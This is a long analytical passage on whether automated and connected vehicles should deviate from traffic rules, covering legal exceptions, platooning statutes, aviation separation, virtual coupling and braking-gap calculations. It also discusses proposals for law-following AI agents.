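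The philosopher Brad Hooker has defended another reply, that the best set of rules would include one about preventing disasters. Nobody would then have to let a patient die to obey a rule about a kerb. The danger is that people keep adding exceptions until following the rules means doing exactly what case-by-case judgement would lead them to do. Schauer accepts that rules and case-by-case judgement are equivalent if an agent may write a rule as specific as it likes when it acts, but he thinks this is irrelevant when one body makes the rules and another follows them.

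Legislatures have written exceptions for many emergencies into the law. Section 34(4) of the Road Traffic Act, for example, provides a defence for driving on a pavement in an emergency. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, has a broader "lesser evils" defence. It covers people who believe they must break a law to avoid a greater harm than the law was meant to prevent, unless the legislature has dealt with the situation specifically or plainly meant to exclude the defence.

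An agent that uses such an exception is still keeping to the law. This considerably weakens the ambulance example, though legislators wrote these defences with human defendants in mind. Inventing an exception is different. A US statute lets police start electronic surveillance without a court order in certain emergencies involving national security or organised crime. An officer might see an equally good reason to do so in another kind of case, but Schauer would be reluctant to let the officer act on it, because that would revise the rule rather than apply it.

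### What the Law Commissions heard

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked about these choices in the review that led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses 178 responses from manufacturers, lawyers, insurers, safety groups, members of the public and others, though not everyone answered every question.

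| Should an automated vehicle ever... | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 said yes (56%) |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 said yes (52%) |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 124 | 46 said yes (37%) |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | about 60 said never, and a similar number said sometimes |
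| edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injuring one who does not move? | 125 | about 60 were strongly against, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with safeguards |

These figures describe only the people who chose to reply. Among them, support fell as the reason for mounting the pavement moved from saving lives to saving time. Opinions also seem to depend on who would bear the risk. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists. Of these, 85 per cent would let an automated car exceed the speed limit for safety, for instance to finish overtaking, and 68 per cent would let it do so to help traffic flow. In a much smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80 per cent said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. One respondent asked whether disabled people near the kerb could get out of the way in time.

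The "accepted tolerances" come from police guidance on enforcement, which allows a margin of 10 per cent plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, feared that any such margin "will effectively become the new limit", because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive. Nobody offered data for this, but it is plausible. Human drivers need a margin because their speedometers and attention are imperfect. An automated car can hold 35 mph precisely, so its manufacturer could treat the margin as a target. At that speed the car carries about 36 per cent more kinetic energy than at 30.

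The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety also rejected the example of a car that must speed up to finish overtaking, saying that designers should program the car to avoid getting into that position. This is a good answer to many cases in which a breach looks necessary, because an earlier, more cautious decision would have removed the need. But it does not cover dangers that others create. Amey, an infrastructure company, gave the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry when it detects a second lorry broken down in the outside lane ahead.

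Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, raised the hardest problem for strict obedience. If pedestrians learn that a car will always stop for them, they can take priority every time and the car will get nowhere. Fox concluded that the car needs some small but credible threat of harm. Other respondents pointed out that a deaf or blind person might not notice the threat, and some suggested warning sounds or routes that avoid crowds.

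A minority wanted different rules for connected vehicles. Andrew Catlin pictured cars crossing each other's paths at junctions without stopping, and the law firm Mills & Reeve said that making automated vehicles imitate human drivers was like designing the first cars to act like horses. Others, including Transport for London, wanted the same Highway Code for everyone. Catlin's junction would work only if everything on it were connected, but a single code would keep some delays that connected cars could avoid.

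The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded that nobody could write precise rules for every situation, and suggested a forum in which developers and regulators could work out how to apply existing rules. So even to build a self-driving car that never broke a rule, developers would need guidance on what words like "reasonable" require.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents that work through computers so that they obey the law. A law-following agent would serve its user or owner loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be too damaging for its owner. The law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it any rights, and the agent would read statutes in ordinary language instead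 of having each one coded in.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with how the law treats other agents. Employees have no duty to carry out illegal instructions. Companies may form only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law. They also argue that the law is a more legitimate guide than a developer's own values, because AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. For a similar reason, Reed and colleagues wanted legislators, not manufacturers, to define a car's goal function.

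O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. They do not insist on obedience to every law, and they say it matters far more that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure about many other settings. They also think it is probably wrong to say that an agent should never do something it predicts may be illegal, partly because legal systems may need some disobedience to develop. The proposal therefore gives only weak support to strict obedience to minor traffic rules, which are the rules connected vehicles have most to gain from breaking.

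An agent must also work out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, though some legal questions never reach a court. They also want a way to tell an honest reading of the law from a rationalisation. Rationalisation is a particular worry when several agents would benefit from the same reading.

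They suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that cannot show that it follows the law. A shared plan needs partners, so such refusals could stop many coordinated deviations before they began. In the narrow street, one law-following car could stop the plan. Such refusals would block good plans as well as bad ones, unless an emergency exception applied.

Developers may not be able to build such agents reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods offer no strong guarantee. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical feasibility as well as its legal basis. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the research agenda. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

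### An illegal U-turn on an empty street

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passenger who tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to save time. The street is empty, and there are no cameras or police. The taxi refuses because the turn is illegal whether or not anyone sees it.

The passenger may still get the turn, because Slavkovik and colleagues hold that machines are tools that extend people's will and that users should therefore be able to override some refusals. To override a legal objection, the user must understand that the act breaks a rule and accept liability for it. Users may also override a warning about their own safety, but not a refusal that protects other people, because those people cannot consent to the risk. This is a position paper, and Slavkovik and colleagues have not yet built the system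 they sketch.

A passenger who accepts liability becomes answerable for the breach but doesn't gain the authority to decide whether the rule applies. On Schauer's view, the passenger is still revising the rule, as much as the police officer would be. The approach also suits coordinated deviation poorly, because when two taxis have to break a rule together, the passenger in one cannot accept liability on behalf of the passenger in the other. The street in the example is empty, but the taxis would have to be sure of that before they treated the objection as purely legal.

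### Ranking the rules in advance

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function *r* that measures how badly a possible course of events breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for instance, might count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

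The order of the rules gives an order of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

*x* may break a rule more seriously than *y* only if *x* breaks a more important rule less seriously. When every rule has its own rank, the car compares its options on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to settle ties.

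One of their examples has an obstacle in the car's lane and a double line beside it. The car is going too fast to stop. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. With invented numbers, the car's options might look like this:

| Option | Speed at impact | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20 km/h | 0 seconds |
| Short swerve | no impact | 2 seconds |
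| Long swerve | no impact | 4 seconds |

The collision rule eliminates braking in lane. The two swerves tie on that rule, so the car chooses between them by the line rule and takes the short one, breaking that lesser rule no more than it has to.

Now suppose the only thing ahead is a slow tractor. An oncoming connected car offers to hold back so that the first car can cross the double line and overtake safely. Neither overtaking nor waiting causes a collision, so the choice again depends on the line rule, and this time the car stays behind the tractor. As long as journey time ranks below the line rule, it would wait whether overtaking saved ten seconds or ten minutes, whereas an agent that judged by outcomes might accept the offer.

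Sharing plans can still change how an option scores on a rule, but not which rule comes first. If the oncoming car in the first example had agreed to brake, a swerve that would have caused a crash might have become safe. The score is also only as accurate as the car's knowledge of its surroundings. Censi and colleagues note that their example assumes the swerve would not endanger other road users outside the picture.

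A strict ranking can also be too rigid. Slowing an unavoidable impact from 20 km/h to 19 would justify a swerve that spent any amount of time across the line, provided it caused no other collision. The result also depends heavily on who sets the ranking. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues had a car pass a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when keeping a safe distance ranked above staying in lane, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when they reversed the order.

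They estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion. They want public debate and regulation, not engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Manufacturers could choose the rest. This could cause trouble when cars have to act together, because two makes with different rankings could each follow their own rulebook perfectly and still reach different answers about which car should cross the line.

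## The case for exceptions granted in advance by the rule-maker

If two makes of car rank the rules differently, neither manufacturer can settle which car should cross the line. Someone with authority over both has to decide, preferably before the cars meet. Supporters of granted exceptions would apply the same reasoning to coordinated deviation in general. They would let some agents depart from the old rule, but they want the rule-maker to decide in advance which agents may do so, how far, and what must happen when the equipment fails.

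An exception granted in advance makes the agent's decision on the road easier. To judge a deviation by its outcome, the agent would have to estimate the effect on everyone nearby, including people who send it no data. Under an exception, it only checks whether the link is working, whether the road is on the approved list and whether there is a driver in the seat, because the rule-maker has already weighed the effects on other people. This approach also leaves changes to the rule with whoever has the authority to make them, as Schauer wanted.

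American states have written many exceptions to the same rule, the one on following distance, and the exceptions differ a great deal.

### What the platooning statutes lift and what they keep

Utah requires drivers to keep a distance that is reasonable and prudent for the speed, the traffic and the condition of the road, and to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. At 80 km/h, two seconds is about 44 metres, and the 15-metre gap in the German trial is less than 0.7 seconds.

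The Utah Legislature's *Vehicle Platooning Amendments* (2018) lifted only the two-second following rule, and only for vehicles behind the leader in a "connected platooning system". The statute defines this as a system in which vehicles communicate with each other to coordinate speed and braking electronically. Every vehicle in the platoon must still keep a reasonable and prudent distance.

This limit on the exception is sensible, because the link between the trucks removes much of the need for a fixed time gap but does not remove the dangers of ice or heavy traffic. A truck that kept 15 metres behind its leader on a slippery road might still break the law. But Utah has not decided in advance what distance is reasonable for linked trucks, so a police officer or a court would have to decide afterwards.

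Other states worded the exception differently. Simon Law, a law firm that surveyed the statutes in 2019, quotes Indiana's definition of a platoon as vehicles that travel faster and closer together than would be "reasonable and prudent without electronic coordination". This implies that coordination can make a short gap reasonable. The Texas law is narrower, since it only lets a connected braking system help the driver keep the distance that the law already requires.

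Utah attaches few other conditions to its exemption. The earlier version covered only test programmes that the transport department had approved and that ran outside urban areas, and it required a report to legislators in each year of testing. The 2018 amendment removed all of these conditions.

Minnesota and Maryland kept much more control. The Minnesota Legislature's *Vehicle Platoons* bars anyone from using a platooning system until the state's transport commissioner has approved a plan that gives the route, times, spacing and vehicles. The commissioner must first consult the commissioner of public safety. According to *Platooning*, a leaflet from Maryland's motor vehicle administration (MDOT MVA), a small team of experts reviews each operator's application and checks the proposed route for steep slopes, dense traffic, roundabouts and people who are not in cars.

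| | Utah | Minnesota | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | None | Plan, for up to one year | Operator and plan, for up to one year |
| **Largest platoon** | No limit | Three vehicles | Two trucks |
| **Drivers** | No special requirement | One in each vehicle, monitoring it at all times | One in each truck, trained on its system |
| **Roads** | No special limit | Approved freeways and expressways | Controlled-access highways |
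| **Duty to other traffic** | Reasonable and prudent distance | Reasonable access to change lanes and to enter or leave the road | Reasonable and prudent driving |
| **Regular reports** | None | None in the statute | Monthly |

Minnesota requires platoons to give other drivers access "notwithstanding any other law to the contrary", so an operator cannot use its approved plan to shut them out. According to *About truck platooning*, from the state's transport department (MnDOT), the system should widen the gap or pause the platoon if a car cuts in. If the system fails, each driver should take over and drive without it.

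States also differ on what happens if the authority does not reply. In Minnesota, MnDOT must review a plan within 60 days, and the operator has no permission until the plan is approved. In Arkansas, a plan takes effect unless the highway commission rejects it within 45 days, and Michigan has the same rule with a 30-day limit. In those two states, an overworked office could therefore grant an exception without anyone having read the plan.

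South Dakota sets some of the most specific conditions on truck platooning permits. *Assessing The Impacts and Challenges of Truck Platooning on Highway Infrastructure* (Gaweesh, Eghan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the permits do not apply on slippery roads or when visibility falls below half a mile. Trucks also may not platoon on Interstate 90 during the Sturgis Motorcycle Rally. Police can suspend a platoon on the spot if conditions are unsafe, and the state can revoke the permit after repeated violations.

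### Many exceptions, few platoons

Gaweesh and colleagues, in a review for Montana's transport department, count 23 states with platooning laws. Their list includes California, which allowed only tests under a law due to lapse in January 2024, and Florida, which provided for a study and a pilot. It omits Maryland, Oregon and Texas. Oregon and Texas both appear in *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2019 Edition* (2019), a guide for legislators from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Removing California and Florida and adding the three omitted states gives 24 states with an exception that covers ordinary freight.

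The exact number depends on how you read the statutes. Ohio's rule on leaving space for overtaking, for example, sets no distance in feet. Simon Law concluded that platooning was not permitted there. But in a 2019 talk, *Overview on Driver-Assistive Truck Platooning*, Peloton Technology, which sold a platooning system, counted Ohio among the states that allowed commercial use.

Very few platoons have used these permissions. Daimler Trucks paused its platooning work in 2019 because it saw "no business case", according to SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022). The fuel savings were disappointing, and shrank further when trucks had to speed up to rejoin a broken platoon. Peloton closed in 2021, the year Maryland opened its scheme. MnDOT's *Truck platooning in Minnesota* lists five approved plans, though approval does not prove that the trucks ran. All five came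 from one carrier, CHS, Inc., and the last expired in August 2025.

The two trucks that ran between Columbus and Indianapolis did carry customers' freight. By August 2025, they had driven more than 2,700 miles in platooning mode and made nearly 50 deliveries, according to CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project* (2025). But they were part of an $8.8 million public project, partly funded by a federal grant, and the project team's slides, *Driving Change*, list its end date as May 2026. Roeth reports in *Trucking moves closer to autonomy* that a recent platooning project achieved measurable fuel savings, so the business case may improve.

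The same project has since turned to trucks that drive individually. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) describes three trucks with automatic braking and lane keeping, each with a driver in the seat. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports that two trucks without cabs began carrying freight between warehouses in Marysville, Ohio, in September 2026, each monitored by a remote operator.

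The platooning statutes therefore show how legislators can write an exception, but provide little evidence of how well one works. There is much more experience with such exceptions in aviation.

### Aircraft at half the old separation

Until the late 1990s, aircraft flying above 29,000 feet generally had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the distance required lower down. Pressure altimeters become less accurate in thin air, and the larger gap allowed for their errors. As instruments improved, aviation authorities halved the gap for suitably equipped aircraft between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. This *reduced vertical separation minimum* began over the North Atlantic in 1997 and created six more cruising levels.

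Appendix G to Part 91 of the American aviation regulations requires an aircraft to have two independent systems for measuring altitude, an automatic control system that holds its altitude to within 65 feet in calm air, and an alarm that sounds if it strays too far. The pilots must know the procedures that apply in this airspace.

The proof is more demanding, because international guidance sets a target of no more than 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from errors in height-keeping equipment. That rate is too low to confirm by waiting for collisions, so monitoring agencies measure how far aircraft stray from their assigned levels and use a mathematical model to estimate how often two of them would collide. They keep measuring after approval because altimeter errors can grow as an aircraft ages.

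If the equipment fails, the pilot must tell the controller, who restores the 2,000-foot gap or moves the aircraft out of that band of airspace. Because the old rule remains as the fallback, neither has to improvise a new one.

American regulators originally required operators to apply for authorisation. Since 2019, they have not required this of most operators whose aircraft continuously broadcast their position and altitude, because they can use the broadcasts to check how accurately the aircraft hold their altitude. A rule-maker can make an exception easier to use as it gets better at checking whether agents meet the conditions.

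This is encouraging for supporters of platooning, but there are far fewer outsiders in the sky than on a motorway. Controllers know which aircraft lack approval, and keep them out or give them the larger gap. They also coordinate the traffic themselves, so the aircraft do not make private plans with each other. On a motorway, nobody can keep unequipped cars away from a platoon or warn each of their drivers.

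### Trains that follow at relative braking distance

Railways normally separate trains by *absolute braking distance*. Each train must be able to stop before the current position of the rear of the train ahead, even if that train never moves again. But if the train ahead is moving at speed, it also needs a long way to stop. Under *virtual coupling*, trains would exchange speed and braking data by radio, and the following train would count on the train ahead to keep moving forward while braking.

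Suppose that both trains travel at speed *v*, and that the second has brakes no stronger than the first. The two minimum gaps are

$$d_{\text{absolute}}=v\tau+\frac{v^{2}}{2b_{2}}+m$$

$$d_{\text{relative}}=v\tau+\frac{v^{2}}{2b_{2}}-\frac{v^{2}}{2b_{1}}+m$$

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the braking rates of the first and second trains, *τ* is the delay before the second train starts to brake, and *m* is a safety margin. As an illustration, take two trains at 144 km/h, or 40 metres per second, that both brake at 0.8 m/s², with a delay of two seconds and a margin of 50 metres. The absolute gap is 1,130 metres and the relative gap is 130. If the second train can manage only 0.7 m/s², perhaps because its wheels are slipping, the relative gap has to grow to about 273 metres.

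The trains would need a reliable radio link, precise measurements of position and speed, and equipment that detects whether any carriages have come loose. Safety is also harder to prove than with ordinary signalling. A conventional railway has to show that a train's brakes are at least as good as it assumes. With virtual coupling, the railway must also show that the first train's brakes are no better than it assumes, because a train that stops unexpectedly fast endangers the one behind.

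The fallback is to return to absolute braking distance, but that takes time. If the link fails when the trains are 130 metres apart, the second must brake at once, and it will be too close by the old standard until the gap has opened. Trains taking different routes at a junction must separate before they reach it, because the points need time to move and lock between them. If the first train hits something and stops almost instantly, the second cannot avoid hitting it, whereas a train at absolute braking distance could usually stop in time.

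Virtual coupling is still mostly a subject of research and trials. Whoever permits it must accept that last risk on behalf of the passengers, who take no part in the trains' plan. A railway at least controls every train on the line, as air traffic controllers do with aircraft, so its safety case does not depend on predicting how a stranger between the two trains will act.

### A standard instead of a list

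Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead of listing the traffic rules that an automated vehicle may break. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The Act defines safely as "to an acceptably safe standard" and legally as with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction.

Ministers must publish a *statement of safety principles* to guide the assessment. The Act sets two aims for the statement: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Ministers must consult the industry and organisations that represent road users and road safety. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle breaks traffic law, the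 regulator can order the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The Act accepts a low risk of infractions, so it tolerates some breaches, but it does not obviously license planned ones. Two cars that agreed to cross a double line together would be choosing to commit an infraction, not just running a small risk of one. The Act also authorises vehicles, not plans shared between them. To allow coordinated deviations, ministers would probably need to say so in the principles or change the underlying traffic law, which would create something like the American exceptions.

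The Act, which became law in May 2024, sets the aims, but the authorisation scheme that will apply them depends on further regulations and is not yet running. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the safety principles in the summer of 2025 and on the wider framework from December 2025 to March 2026. It planned to allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

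### Whether exceptions come too late

A rule-maker that has to approve each departure from a rule may take years, and meanwhile agents must follow a rule that no longer suits them. In the sugar-beet industry on the border of North Dakota and Minnesota, for example, Minn-Dak Farmers Cooperative and the defence company Kratos sent North Dakota's transport department the *Kratos/MDFC Sugarbeet Hauling Platooning Plan* (2022) in September 2022. The plan was for a human-driven truck followed by a driverless one.

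North Dakota granted a waiver for a beet cooperative's driverless trucks. MPR News' *Ag industry testing driverless trucks to solve labor shortage* (2023) reports that Minnesota did not, because its law covers such trucks only on freeways and expressways. About 70 per cent of the cooperative's beets grow in Minnesota, so the trucks made no economic sense unless they could cross the state line. The class of road stopped the plan in Minnesota, not a dangerously short gap between the trucks. The second truck followed 300 feet behind the first and had a person in the driver's seat during the pilot.

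More than two years later, Minnesota legislators introduced *HF 3553* (2026), a bill to allow a vehicle platooning pilot on named rural roads. Both the state and the counties concerned would have to approve each plan, and the pilot would end in January 2030 (Burress, 2026, *Vehicle platooning pilot project*).

For platooning as a whole, though, the law came first. Twenty states had exceptions for commercial use by the middle of 2019, the year Daimler decided there was no business case. Firms interested in running platoons on motorways mostly lacked a business reason to do so, and faster legislation would not have given them one.

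Some delay is also justified. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure* (Song, Freyre and Soe, 2026) examines platoons on rural two-lane roads, where a car has to use the oncoming lane to overtake. It concludes that long platoons can operate safely on multilane highways but need strict limits on two-lane roads. A legislature that had opened every road to platoons in 2019 would have acted without that analysis. Montana has chosen to wait for evidence. Under the Montana Legislature's *Platooning* (2025), the transport department must study whether platooning can be safe in the state's terrain and weather, and may write rules only if it finds that platooning can be safe there.

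The harm done by waiting also matters. Aviation authorities began studying reduced separation in the early 1980s, and the United States did not adopt it in domestic airspace until 2005. In the meantime, aircraft burned more fuel than necessary, but the old separation kept them safe. Bonnefon and colleagues held that efficiency never justifies breaking a traffic rule, so on their view an operator losing only time and fuel can wait. A rule that caused injuries would give the operator a much better reason to be impatient and the rule-maker a much better reason to act quickly.

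### Who writes the exception

The firms that ask for an exception usually know the technology best and have the most to gain. Peloton Technology (2018) briefed Maryland's transport department on platooning in December 2018, less than three years before the state opened its scheme. The briefing shows that the company had access to the department, but it doesn't show that the company wrote the law. Peloton also told the department about studies that had found significant negative effects at some congested interchanges, though it said platoons would probably break up in such traffic anyway.

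The Competitive Enterprise Institute went further and drafted laws for every jurisdiction that lacked a suitable exemption. Its preferred "strong amendment" would exempt any vehicle behind the leader in a procession "if the speed of each vehicle is automatically coordinated", and would prevent agencies from adding restrictions. Utah kept the duty to follow at a reasonable and prudent distance, but this amendment would remove it in many states. It does not require a driver or any particular braking performance. The institute also drafted a milder version that lets an agency write rules, but only the least restrictive ones that ensure safety. The milder version for American Samoa begins by amending the Alaska code, which suggests that some drafts involved little local study.

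The Minnesota bill also fits one applicant closely. All five of its routes lead through Breckenridge to the North Dakota border, and one starts at a Minn-Dak site whose address the drafters had left blank. In *Autonomous Sugarbeet Hauling*, slides making the cooperative's case for the pilot, Metzger calls the technology "proven" by more than 100,000 miles of driving. That is a small sample for judging rare accidents. Even if nobody died in those miles, one could be 95 per cent confident only that the trucks cause fewer than about three deaths per 100,000 miles. The rate on American roads as a whole is roughly one death per 80 million miles.

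The rule-maker needs firms' data, so excluding them from the process would not solve this. It can, however, make sure that others take part and that the firm does not judge its own results. Montana's law requires the transport department to consult groups such as ranchers, pedestrians and tribal governments before it proposes any rules. The Minnesota bill would require the road authorities, not the cooperative, to report on safety and traffic by January 2029, a year before the permission expires. An expiry date helps because the firm then has to make its case again, with evidence from the road, whereas without one opponents would have to persuade the legislature to withdraw the permission.

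How well these safeguards work depends on the people who use them. A county with a few thousand residents may have nobody who can check a braking model, and it may be reluctant to challenge the cooperative, which is an important local business. But the cooperative would face even less scrutiny if its trucks could decide for themselves when the law applied.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Reed and colleagues rejected a special rulebook for automated vehicles because nobody could list all the exceptions it would need. The platooning statutes partly avoid this problem by permitting one kind of conduct and attaching general duties to it, without trying to list every exception. The phrase "reasonable and prudent" covers ice as well as hazards no legislator thought of, such as a mattress on the road. However, someone must still interpret the words, and in a driverless truck that task may fall to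 the software.

Song and colleagues propose another approach, which replaces fixed limits with an algorithm that sets the largest permitted number of trucks from the shape of the road and the current oncoming traffic. A platoon might have to shorten on a winding stretch and could grow again on a straight one. They also designed a control system that opens a gap in the platoon to let an overtaking car in. They tested these ideas in simulation, so the results depend on how accurately the model represents real drivers.

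An algorithm like this resembles the goal function that Reed and colleagues wanted legislatures to enact, but is narrower. It would set a limit that the trucks had to obey and could not weigh against their fuel bill. The rule-maker would approve the method of setting the limit instead of the limit itself, and would need to understand the method well enough to know what it was approving.

Agents should follow the ordinary rule wherever no exception applies. If two linked trucks meet a situation their permit does not cover, they uncouple and keep the normal distance. They use some extra fuel, and the rule-maker can consider covering the case in future. This works well when the ordinary rule is safe, as it usually is for spacing.

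It does not help the two cars in the narrow street with an ambulance between them. Following the ordinary rule there causes the harm, and the patient cannot wait for an amendment. Someone who relies on granted exceptions has to hope that the legislature has also written a general defence for emergencies, like the British one for driving on a pavement, and that it covers a joint decision by two machines.

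## Whether coordination makes a deviation safe for people outside the group

Two linked trucks can be safe from hitting each other and still endanger a driver who pulls in between them. The danger to that driver depends on measurable factors, such as how hard each vehicle brakes and how soon it detects that the one ahead is slowing. Electronic coordination does more to justify a short following distance than almost any other breach of a traffic rule, so following distance is a good case to start with.

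### What a radio link removes

Suppose that two vehicles travel at the same speed and the first brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The second starts braking a little later. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be at least

$$d_{\min}=v\tau+\frac{v^{2}}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_F}-\frac{1}{b_L}\right)$$

where *v* is the speed, *τ* is the delay before the second vehicle brakes, and *b*_F and *b*_L are the braking rates of the follower and the leader. The first term is the distance the follower covers before it reacts. The second is the extra distance it needs if its brakes are weaker. This is the formula for trains under virtual coupling, without the safety margin. It can fail if the follower has the stronger brakes and a short delay, since the two may then come closest while they are still moving.

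At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, with a leader that brakes at 7 m/s² and a follower that manages 6, the formula gives these gaps:

| How the follower learns that the leader is braking | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Extra for weaker brakes | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human driver sees it | 1.5 s | 42 m | 9 m | 51 m |
| The follower's own sensors detect it | 0.5 s | 14 m | 9 m | 23 m |
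| A radio message reports it | 0.1 s | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m |

Most of the reduction in the gap between vehicles comes from replacing the human driver with sensors, which need no cooperation from the vehicle ahead. The radio link shortens the gap further, from 23 metres to 12, and only those 11 metres depend on coordination. If the link fails, the following vehicle immediately needs a 23-metre gap again.

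Suppose two vehicles are 12 metres apart and the radio link between them drops just as the leader brakes hard. The follower's sensors detect the braking half a second later, and it hits the leader at a relative speed of about 21 km/h. If the follower had to rely on its driver, the relative speed would be about 39 km/h. A link failure in light traffic may do no harm, because the follower can drop back before anything happens. But heavy traffic could both crowd the radio channel and make sudden braking more likely, so link failures and sudden braking may not be independent.

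Researchers use simulations to study platoons that lose communication while braking, because staging this on a public road would be reckless. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulates a platoon of ten vehicles braking for a crash ahead while some of their messages are lost and traffic in the next lane prevents them from going around it. *In-Vehicle Human-Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a person in a moving driving simulator has to take over when the link cuts out as the lead vehicle starts to brake.

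A faster link does not reduce the 9 metres needed for weaker brakes. If a heavy load or worn brakes reduced the follower's deceleration to 5 m/s², that distance would grow to 22 metres, and a 12-metre gap would be unsafe even if the message arrived instantly. Public explanations of platooning sometimes leave out differences in braking. One example is *Essentials of Truck Platooning* (2019), a handout from South Dakota's transport department, which says trucks can travel about 36 feet (11 metres) apart because the link eliminates the driver's perception and reaction time.

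Linked vehicles could deal with the mismatch by agreeing that the leader will never brake harder than the follower can. In the example, the leader would brake at no more than 6 m/s², and the gap could be 9 metres shorter. But the same 9 metres would be added to the leader's stopping distance, which would rise from 55 metres to 64, making the leader more likely to hit a child who ran into the road.

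### When a car pulls into the gap

A car 4.5 metres long that enters the middle of a 12-metre gap between two trucks has less than 4 metres at each end. Its driver takes about 1.5 seconds to react to the truck in front. The truck behind can detect the car with its sensors but receives no message from it, and cars usually brake harder than trucks. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs to be about 35 metres behind the front truck, and the rear truck needs to be about 30 metres behind the car. Including the car's length, the trucks would have to be about 70 metres apart for everyone to be safe.

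At 80 km/h, the maximum speed in the German trial, the same calculation gives about 55 metres, close to the 50 that German law requires. The braking rates are assumptions, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the legal distance is roughly what a car needs to enter safely, as the Austrian tribunal's reading of Austria's rule would imply.

The rear truck can make room once the car is there, but if it drops back at 3 metres per second, it needs almost nine seconds to widen a 4-metre gap to 30 metres. Braking harder would protect the car sooner but would surprise whoever is driving behind the platoon.

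This situation does not arise in the model that Cai and colleagues used to prove that their self-driving cars never collide. Every car in the model always has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. If a lane change would leave the car behind without room for its own backup plan, the car changing lanes must first request priority. It may not send the request if the car behind could not make enough room even by braking fully. A human driver who needs the next exit will not send a request, and may not know that the trucks are following too closely for a car to move in safely.

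### What happened on real roads

Recent figures from Ohio mostly measure how much the trucks platooned. DriveOhio (2025), the state's office for new transport technology, counted nearly 50 hours of platooning in the first three months for the pair that ran between Columbus and Indianapolis. Roeth describes a DriveOhio platoon whose two trucks covered a combined 24,422 miles on rural highways, platooned 40 per cent of the time and saved 319 gallons of diesel, but does not give the number of cut-ins or emergency stops.

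An earlier Ohio trial did count cut-ins. EASE Logistics, a haulage company, used two trucks with a prototype system from Bosch to carry customers' freight from September 2023 to February 2024. The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) records 332 cut-ins over about 5,050 miles of platooning, or one every 15 miles. Most happened around Columbus. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the system also registered a cut-in when one of the trucks changed lanes while the platoon was still switched on.

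None of these cut-ins caused a crash. On average, the following truck was almost 40 metres from the vehicle that had moved in, which is more than the 30 metres calculated above. But the trucks' target gap was usually 1.7 seconds, much longer than the 0.43 seconds it takes to travel 12 metres at 100 km/h. The drivers also switched off platooning after every cut-in, as the trial's safety plan required. The results are therefore good evidence for a cautious platoon with an alert driver, but weak evidence for one that relies on its link to stay much closer.

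The trial's collision-avoidance system activated six times. Two activations were proper responses to sudden braking ahead. The other four were false alarms, in which the system registered a passing vehicle as too close in front. Such a false alarm may make the driver behind the trucks brake without protecting the trucks from any danger. Drivers also reported that platooning sometimes switched off for no apparent reason and that the radar picked up guardrails and bridge supports. They wanted an alert when the system was not working.

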